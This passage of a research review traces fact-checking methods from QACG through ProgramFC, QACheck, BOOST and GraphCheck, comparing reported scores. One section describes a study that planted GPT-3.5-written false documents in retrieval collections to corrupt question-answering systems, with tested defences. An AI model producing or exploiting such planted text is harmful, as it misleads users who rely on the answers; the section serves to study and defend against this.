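The choice of passages is a more serious problem. The released code generates claims from the evidence in FEVER's training file. For supported and refuted claims, that evidence consists of sentences that FEVER's annotators marked as useful for checking. The code doesn't use the annotators' claims or labels, but it does rely on their selection of sentences. A developer who had only a collection of articles on a new subject would have to choose the passages some other way.

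Pan and colleagues' "test set" is probably FEVER's public development set. The official test labels are hidden, as *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020) notes, and the team released only a training file and a development file. Their training script evaluates the checker on the development file every 1,000 steps. They say that they saved the best epoch, but not which data they used to choose it. If they used the development file, human labels helped to choose the final checker, and its scores on that file are a little too high. The script doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the evaluation took place during training.

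Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, later defined "zero-shot" differently, separating zero-shot generalization, in which a model faces a task it never trained for, from zero-shot transfer, in which it trains on one dataset and is tested on a related one. QACG fits neither category well, because its checker trains on the same task and subject matter as the test, but with machine-made labels. Strong and colleagues describe earlier zero-shot work, including QACG, as relying largely on generated training samples and on knowledge of the target domain.

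### An ordinary NLI model does as well on Symmetric

Yuan and Vlachos (2023), in *Zero-Shot Fact-Checking with Semantic Triples and Knowledge Graphs*, avoid training on claims. Their program splits the claim and the evidence into triples of subject, relation and object, and an NLI model compares them. If the evidence refutes any triple in the claim, the program labels the whole claim refuted. Their method also depends on human labels, because the NLI model was trained on MultiNLI and they set three thresholds using labelled FEVER claims.

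A later paper criticises Pan and colleagues for testing only with the correct evidence supplied. The researchers tried to contact Pan's team, got no reply, and so could compare their system with QACG only on the Symmetric test set. Their system got 79.8% right, against 77.1% for QACG and 75.9% for BEVERS, a leading checker trained on FEVER's human labels.

The result that most weakens the case for QACG comes from one of Yuan and Vlachos's baselines, RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI, which scored 78.9% without triples or fact-checking data. Pan and colleagues had found that NLI transferred poorly and blamed differences between the two tasks and their texts. But their NLI model was BERT-base, and Yuan and Vlachos got only 51.7% from RoBERTa-base. The weakness disappears on this test with the larger model. Its 1.8-point lead over QACG could be due to chance, so the two are best treated as tied,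 whereas Pan and colleagues had found QACG far ahead of NLI.

On three-label FEVER with retrieved evidence, the large NLI model scored 58.1% and the full system scored 61.3%. QACG's score of 62.6 isn't comparable because its checker received the correct evidence for supported and refuted claims.

### A puzzling result with Llama

Four years after the QACG paper, Zhao and Flanigan (2025), in *SYNTHVERIFY*, tried its released claims on newer models. In their own competing method, GPT-4o-mini generates a subject area, writes an evidence document about it and then writes claims of all three types. They measured balanced accuracy on eight datasets.

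Llama-3-8B averaged 39.8 without training, 42.7 after fine-tuning on QACG's claims and 59.9 after fine-tuning on the newer data. For InternLM2.5-7B, the averages were 49.6, 51.9 and 62.8. Variety of subjects is a more likely reason for the newer data's success than cleaner labels, since five of the eight datasets have little to do with the kind of Wikipedia claim that QACG generates. Cleaner labels don't seem to be the reason because, in a check of 50 examples, the labels matched the majority of three human annotators only 79.6% of the time.

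That can't explain the result on FEVER itself, where Llama scored 37.7 after training on QACG's claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each label, and by that measure the much smaller RoBERTa checker scored 62.0 on the three-label test in 2021. Several things differ:

- The downloaded claims may not be the ones behind the paper's results, given that the released code uses another question generator.
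- RoBERTa learned through a classification layer, with all its weights free to change. Llama learned to write the label as text, and Zhao and Flanigan used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.
- All their FEVER scores are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a sample of about 300 claims. An error of five or six points would be unremarkable with so few, but not one of 24.

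The untrained Llama scored 33.3 on FEVER, exactly what a model gets by giving every claim the same label. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), the same model, also untrained, got 89.3% of FEVER claims right when it had the correct evidence. Even if that test had only two labels, the difference suggests a problem with Zhao and Flanigan's prompt or with how they read the answers. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised Llama's average across eight datasets to 45.2, higher than training on QACG's claims did. Zhao and Flanigan print the average as 42.7, but their eight scores average 45.2.

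So the 37.7 is poor evidence about the quality of QACG's claims. The comparison between the two training sets is more reliable because both went through the same procedure, and both models scored higher with the newer data on all eight datasets. Even so, Llama's FEVER score with that data was 59.3, slightly below RoBERTa's earlier score with QACG.

### Language models without training

If the 89.3% is right, an off-the-shelf model with eight billion parameters now does better on FEVER than the QACG checker did, without any generated claims. Fine-tuning that model on FEVER raised its accuracy only to 90.3%. QACG's checker is more than twenty times smaller, which still matters when checking millions of claims cheaply.

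Some of the 89.3% may come from memory. The untrained model scored 75.3% when given only the claim, and much of FEVER concerns well-known facts that would have appeared in its pretraining data. Strong and colleagues also warn that Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens of training text probably included some fact-checking datasets, and FEVER has been public since 2018.

Models trained on FEVER still rely on the claim. In *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), classifiers that could see the claim were about 84% accurate, but they tended to keep the original verdict when the researchers swapped the evidence and left the claim unchanged. A classifier restricted to the evidence part of the input was only about 44% accurate. After the swap, it followed the new evidence 46% of the time and kept the old label 23% of the time.

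Results are lower when the model has to search for evidence. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) allowed each model up to three searches per claim on a FEVER sample with equal numbers of each label. GPT-4o chose the right label for 74.3% of claims, Llama-3.1-8B for 67.4% and Qwen2.5-7B for 66.1%. The sample included only claims that GPT-4o had labelled correctly when given the evidence, so nearly all of GPT-4o's errors come from having to search. GPT-4o found both the right label and exactly the right evidence for 41.1% of claims. Reinforcement learning with a search engine raised a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 62.8% to 69.6% on labels, and from 19.0% to 49.1% on labels and evidence together.

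*I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) reports much lower figures, 62% for Qwen3-32B and 44% for Llama-3.3-70B, on 1,800 FEVER items. That experiment converted FEVER's labels into "compliance levels", and several small trained models scored 99.7% on it, far above the usual results on FEVER, so it probably measures something other than the standard task. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than any in these tests and would very likely score higher.

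## The authors' later work on new subjects and multi-step claims

QACG's claims mostly restate one fact from one sentence, and the team had tested it only on Wikipedia. In 2023 members of the team published four papers that relate to these limitations or to the evidence that checkers rely on. Liangming Pan, by then a postdoctoral researcher with Wang in Santa Barbara, and Min-Yen Kan co-authored all four, and Wang co-authored two.

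Like QACG, three of the papers aim to work with few labelled claims, and two of these also use questions and answers as the main tool. But none of the three trains a checker on claims generated by QACG. ProgramFC and QACheck, the two systems for complicated claims, prompt existing language models with a handful of worked examples, without any new training.

### From Wikipedia to climate, science and health

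Pan, Zhang and Kan prepared 11 datasets from eight sources, trained RoBERTa-large on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. Even with the best training set for each test dataset, the model scored 20.8% lower on average than one trained on that dataset's own claims.

Claims that people write for a dataset, such as FEVER's, were surprisingly good training data for checking real-world claims. On real-world datasets, performance dropped by an average of 36.9% for models trained on these written claims and 56% for models trained on real-world claims from another source. Most of this advantage comes from dataset size. When every training set had only 800 examples, the real-world claims transferred slightly better.

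The team then generated claims for the new subjects with BART-gen, a BART model trained on FEVER's human-labelled claims. Given a label, some entity names and a piece of evidence, BART-gen writes a claim to match. It generated six claims for each piece of evidence in a target dataset, and the team trained a checker on them. The table gives macro F1 for this checker and for one trained on all of FEVER, before and after fine-tuning on 150 labelled claims from the target dataset.

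| Target | FEVER | BART-gen | FEVER + 150 | BART-gen + 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, several sentences of evidence | 45.0 | 46.5 | 55.1 | 46.9 |
| Climate, one sentence | 48.7 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
| Science, whole abstract | 45.0 | 47.8 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| Science, selected sentences | 56.2 | 54.6 | 76.4 | 59.0 |
| Public health | 21.6 | 69.8 | 40.9 | 70.5 |

Without target labels, BART-gen does better on four of the five targets, with an average gain of 10.8 points across all five. Nearly all of that gain comes from public health, and the average on the other four is only 1.5 points. Pan and his co-authors suggest that generated claims helped there because the health dataset has few NEI claims. That can't explain the FEVER checker's low score on public health, since that checker never trained on the health dataset. A two-label version trained on FEVER scored 58.3 on the same subject,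 so the FEVER checker probably labelled too many health claims NEI.

With 150 labelled claims, the FEVER checker leads on three targets instead of one. On scientific claims with selected sentences, it reaches 76.4, compared with 54.3 for a model trained only on the full set of 868 scientific claims. The team attributes BART-gen's smaller gains to wrong labels. In a human check, about 30% of its claims didn't match the requested label. For example, a claim meant to be refuted might be unverifiable. QACG makes a refuted claim by replacing a correct answer, whereas BART-gen has to learn from examples how to refute a passage.

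BioBERT and SciBERT, versions of BERT pretrained on scientific text, beat ordinary BERT on the climate, science and health datasets by an average of 21.4% and 12.7%, respectively. After training on FEVER, though, BioBERT scored below the larger RoBERTa on all of these datasets except public health.

### A program for each claim

More than 87% of FEVER's claims need only one Wikipedia article. Pan, Wu and five colleagues, including Wang, turned to multi-hop claims in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (2023). A checker can settle these claims only by combining several pieces of evidence. Their example is the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada. No single article is likely to settle this, and the claim doesn't name the director.

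Their system, ProgramFC, has a language model write a short reasoning program for each claim. The model is Codex, which OpenAI trained on computer code. Its prompt contains 20 claims with finished programs, followed by the new claim. Each step of a program has three parts:

Sᵢ = (fᵢ, Aᵢ, Vᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the function to call, Aᵢ is the input, and Vᵢ is the variable that stores the result. There are three functions. Question answers a question, Verify judges a simple claim true or false, and Predict combines earlier results with AND, OR and NOT. FLAN-T5, a model that Google trained to follow instructions on many tasks, carries out Question and Verify. For the claim about the two directors, the program runs as follows:

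1. Verify that Cameron was born in Canada. The result is true.
2. Question: who directed *Interstellar*? The answer is Christopher Nolan.
3. Verify that the person from step 2 was born in Canada. The interpreter fills in Nolan's name, and the result is false.
4. Predict the verdict from step 1 AND step 3. Since one of them is false, the claim is false.

Codex generates five programs for each claim, with some randomness so that they differ, and the final verdict is the majority result. Readers can also inspect the steps to see whether a wrong verdict came from the wrong question in the program or an incorrect answer from FLAN-T5.

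Unlike QACG's checker, ProgramFC can't output NEI. FLAN-T5 has to answer true or false even when the evidence is insufficient.

### How much the programs help

The main test was HOVER, a dataset of claims that draw on two, three or four Wikipedia articles, with each article counting as one "hop". The table shows the systems' macro F1 scores when they received the correct evidence.

| Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
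|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, asked directly | 73.69 | 65.66 | 58.08 |
| Codex, asked directly | 70.63 | 66.46 | 63.49 |
| DeBERTaV3-NLI | 77.22 | 65.98 | 60.49 |
| ProgramFC, one program | 74.10 | 66.13 | 65.69 |
| ProgramFC, five programs | 75.65 | 68.48 | 66.75 |

DeBERTaV3-NLI is a classifier trained on 885,242 labelled examples from FEVER and four NLI datasets. It has a small lead over ProgramFC on two-hop claims, which could be chance, but falls well behind on four-hop claims. ProgramFC beats FLAN-T5 asked directly by 2.0 points at two hops and 8.7 at four, although FLAN-T5 does the checking in both cases. On four-hop claims, an 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 with programs does about as well as the 11-billion-parameter version asked directly.

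The second test used FEVEROUS, whose evidence includes sentences and table cells from Wikipedia. The team kept the 2,962 claims that need only sentences. ProgramFC scored 92.69 on these, but FLAN-T5 already scored 90.81 when asked directly, which left little room for improvement.

When the systems had to search Wikipedia themselves, ProgramFC's HOVER scores fell to 70.30, 63.43 and 57.74, between one and three points above FLAN-T5. Programs help the search by identifying what to look for. Nolan's name isn't in the original claim, so a search on that claim may miss his biography. Searching step by step found 37.1% more of the necessary paragraphs for four-hop claims than a single search.

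Annotators examined 300 claims that ProgramFC had misjudged, 100 for each number of hops. All the programs could run, but 71% of the failures at two hops came from a wrong answer in a correct program, while 77% at four hops came from a faulty program, usually one with the wrong structure. One claim was that a ghost town called Emery is near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up a city near Emery and the city by the turnpike, then checked whether the two cities were near each other, when it should have checked whether Emery itself was near the city by the turnpike.

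The 77% is a share of the failures, not of all four-hop programs. The annotators didn't examine the programs that produced correct verdicts. Some of those programs may also be faulty, since with only two labels a bad program has a good chance of producing the right one. A correct verdict therefore doesn't prove that the explanation shown to the user is sound.

ProgramFC takes four to five times as much computing time as asking FLAN-T5 directly. In preliminary tests, Codex also had trouble writing correct programs for claims whose wording doesn't reveal the steps needed to check them. For example, to check that Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop, a program has to compare his lifetime with the date of the laptop's invention, and the claim mentions neither. Pan and colleagues note that many real claims are like this, whereas the wording of most claims in HOVER and FEVEROUS reveals the steps.

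### One question at a time

Codex writes the whole program before any answers are available. *QACHECK* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which Wang did not co-author, describes a system that chooses each question based on the answers so far. A language model, InstructGPT, first assesses whether there is enough information to decide whether the claim is true. If not, it writes a question, another component answers it, and InstructGPT assesses whether the answer adds anything useful. The loop stops when there is enough information or after five rounds, and the system then gives a verdict with a reason.

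For the claim that sunlight reaches the deepest part of the Black Sea, the questions are how deep the sea is and how far light travels through water. The claim doesn't state the second question, so it is more like the Aristotle case than the one about the two directors. The paper doesn't report how often QACheck finds such questions.

On HOVER, QACheck scored 55.67, 54.67 and 52.35 on two-, three- and four-hop claims, compared with 54.27, 54.18 and 52.88 for ProgramFC. These scores are much lower than those in the table above because neither system had any documents, so both relied on the language models' memory. Guessing gives about 50, so the comparison mainly shows that memory isn't enough for these claims. It doesn't show which way of asking questions is better.

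In *BOOST*, Hu, Long and Wang (2025) made a more informative comparison by running ProgramFC and QACheck with a search over Wikipedia. (This Wang is Wenya Wang of Nanyang Technological University.) ProgramFC scored higher on two-hop claims, 70.51 to 65.65, while QACheck scored higher on four-hop claims, 57.74 to 55.74. Hu and colleagues suspect that QACheck asks unnecessary questions about simple claims.

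### When the evidence is false

All these systems treat the evidence as reliable. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), by Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan, Wenhu Chen, Preslav Nakov, Min-Yen Kan and William Yang Wang, examines what happens when it isn't. The team tested systems that answer questions by searching a text collection, as ProgramFC's Question step does when it isn't given evidence.

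They used 1,500 questions answerable from Wikipedia and 1,534 about COVID-19 news. For each question, GPT-3.5 produced one false or possibly false document, which they added to the collection. Some documents contained only the model's accidental errors, while others were written to support a false answer. The additions made up about 0.1% of the news collection and at most 0.02% of the Wikipedia one. These shares understate the attack, because every test question had a document aimed at it.

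The test covered four systems, which combined two search methods with two models that read the results. On Wikipedia questions, the best system answered 49.7% correctly with the clean collection, 47.4% with accidental errors added and 30.5% with the most harmful kind of deliberately misleading text. The worst drop was from 28.2% to 3.5%, a relative loss of 87%, in a system that used BM25, a keyword search method that ProgramFC also uses. These papers include no test of ProgramFC on a polluted collection, but it has no step for judging whether a source is trustworthy.

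The most harmful text restated the false answer in different words. This text would be less likely to fool a person than a realistic article, so judging false text by how convincing people find it can miss text that misleads a machine.

The team tried three defences:

- A classifier for machine-written text worked very well when trained on the same kind of documents, with scores of 91.4 to 99.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing. When trained on other machine-written text, it scored only 50.7 to 64.8. It also detects who wrote a text, not whether the text is true.
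- Warning the reading model that some passages might be misleading raised accuracy in one case, lowered it in another and made no difference in the third.
- Splitting the passages into groups, answering from each group and taking a majority vote helped in all three cases. It recovered between a third and a half of the accuracy lost to false text, but it requires several model calls per question.

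Giving the reading model more passages, in the hope of diluting the false ones, did little or made things worse.

In 2021 Pan, Wang and their co-authors had advised against publishing generated claims, though they then did so. This time they announced in the paper itself that they were releasing the false documents. They argued that anyone could make similar text with OpenAI's public service, and that other researchers needed the material to build defences.

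### Programs after Codex

In *BOOST*, Hu and colleagues mainly aimed to replace ProgramFC's hand-written examples. Their system starts with 40 labelled claims and their evidence. GPT-4o-mini writes programs for some of the claims, and the stronger GPT-4o analyses the programs' errors and revises written advice on splitting claims and searching. The system then generates new example programs that follow the advice and keeps the set that scores best.

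With GPT-4o-mini running every step, BOOST scored 65.79 overall on HOVER and ProgramFC scored 62.29. On FEVEROUS they scored 85.07 and 80.32. QACheck's F1 on four-hop claims is 0.9 points higher than BOOST's, although Hu and colleagues write that BOOST beats all the earlier methods.

A newer model did not improve ProgramFC's overall performance on HOVER. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored about the same as in 2023 on two-hop claims (70.51, compared with 70.30) and lower on three-hop claims (59.59, compared with 63.43) and four-hop claims (55.74, compared with 57.74). Search seems to be the main obstacle. In Hu and colleagues' test, the top ten results contained only 23.5% of the evidence needed for four-hop claims with ProgramFC and 26.2% with BOOST, so even a better model would have to rely on memory for the rest.

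*GraphCheck* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) replaces the program with a graph. GPT-4o splits a claim into small facts and uses placeholders for any person or thing the claim doesn't name. One claim concerns a musician from Tall Birds who plays percussion in a band formed in Issaquah, Washington. FLAN-T5 can look for the musician or the band first, and the band is easier because its home town is a good search term. GraphCheck tries up to five orders and accepts the claim if all the facts check out in any one order. This makes it less likely to reject a true claim because of a poor search order, but it also gives false claims more chances to be accepted.

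Their experiments also weaken the case for programs. With the correct evidence included, FLAN-T5 scored 63.22 on four-hop claims when asked directly, and ProgramFC, now using GPT-4o to write its programs, scored 63.79. ProgramFC's advantage had shrunk from 8.7 points in 2023 to 0.6. On two-hop claims, asking directly was ahead by almost seven points. The set-ups differ, since Jeon and Lee mixed other search results in with the correct evidence, but the benefit of a program clearly depends on how well the direct method is set up. GraphCheck did better, scoring 78.53 on two-hop claims and 66.58 on four-hop claims.

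When the systems had to search, the best results came from using FLAN-T5 to judge each whole claim first and GraphCheck to examine only the claims FLAN-T5 rejected. This combination scored 73.73, 64.96 and 63.13 on HOVER. However, only 64.4% of the claims FLAN-T5 accepted were supported, and GraphCheck never checks the wrongly accepted ones.

Splitting a claim lets errors accumulate. If a true claim becomes four facts and each check is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. Sun, Wang and Xu (2026) argue in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* that splitting also brings in irrelevant entities and evidence, so they filter the evidence against the whole claim instead. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) notes that some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, handle complex claims without splitting them, though at a higher price. Models have improved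 a great deal since o1-preview, which makes a fixed program harder to justify on accuracy alone, though it still leaves a record of which step produced which result.

DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on political fact-checking and concluded that the models need curated context to be reliable, even when they can reason and search the web.

Researchers continue to build on ProgramFC and compare new systems with it. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a version that runs on the open model Qwen3-8B, and *ReflectFact* (2026) lists ProgramFC among its ten baselines. *Program-Guided Refinement with Debate* has two language-model agents argue over the errors in a faulty program before a third rewrites it. *Fact Verification on Knowledge Graph via Programmatic Graph Reasoning* (2025) applies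 programs to knowledge graphs and reports 86.82% accuracy on FactKG. Pan and Nakov, two of ProgramFC's authors, returned to the method in a 2025 patent, *System and method for fact-checking complex claims with program-guided reasoning*.

*CECOR* (2026) describes a system that learns to correct false claims. It uses programs like ProgramFC's to make training data, which was QACG's original purpose. A language model writes a program for a correct multi-hop claim, and the system uses the program's steps to decide where to insert an error. QACG could only replace the answer to a single question, but a program shows how the facts in a claim depend on one another, so the system can insert the error at any link between them.
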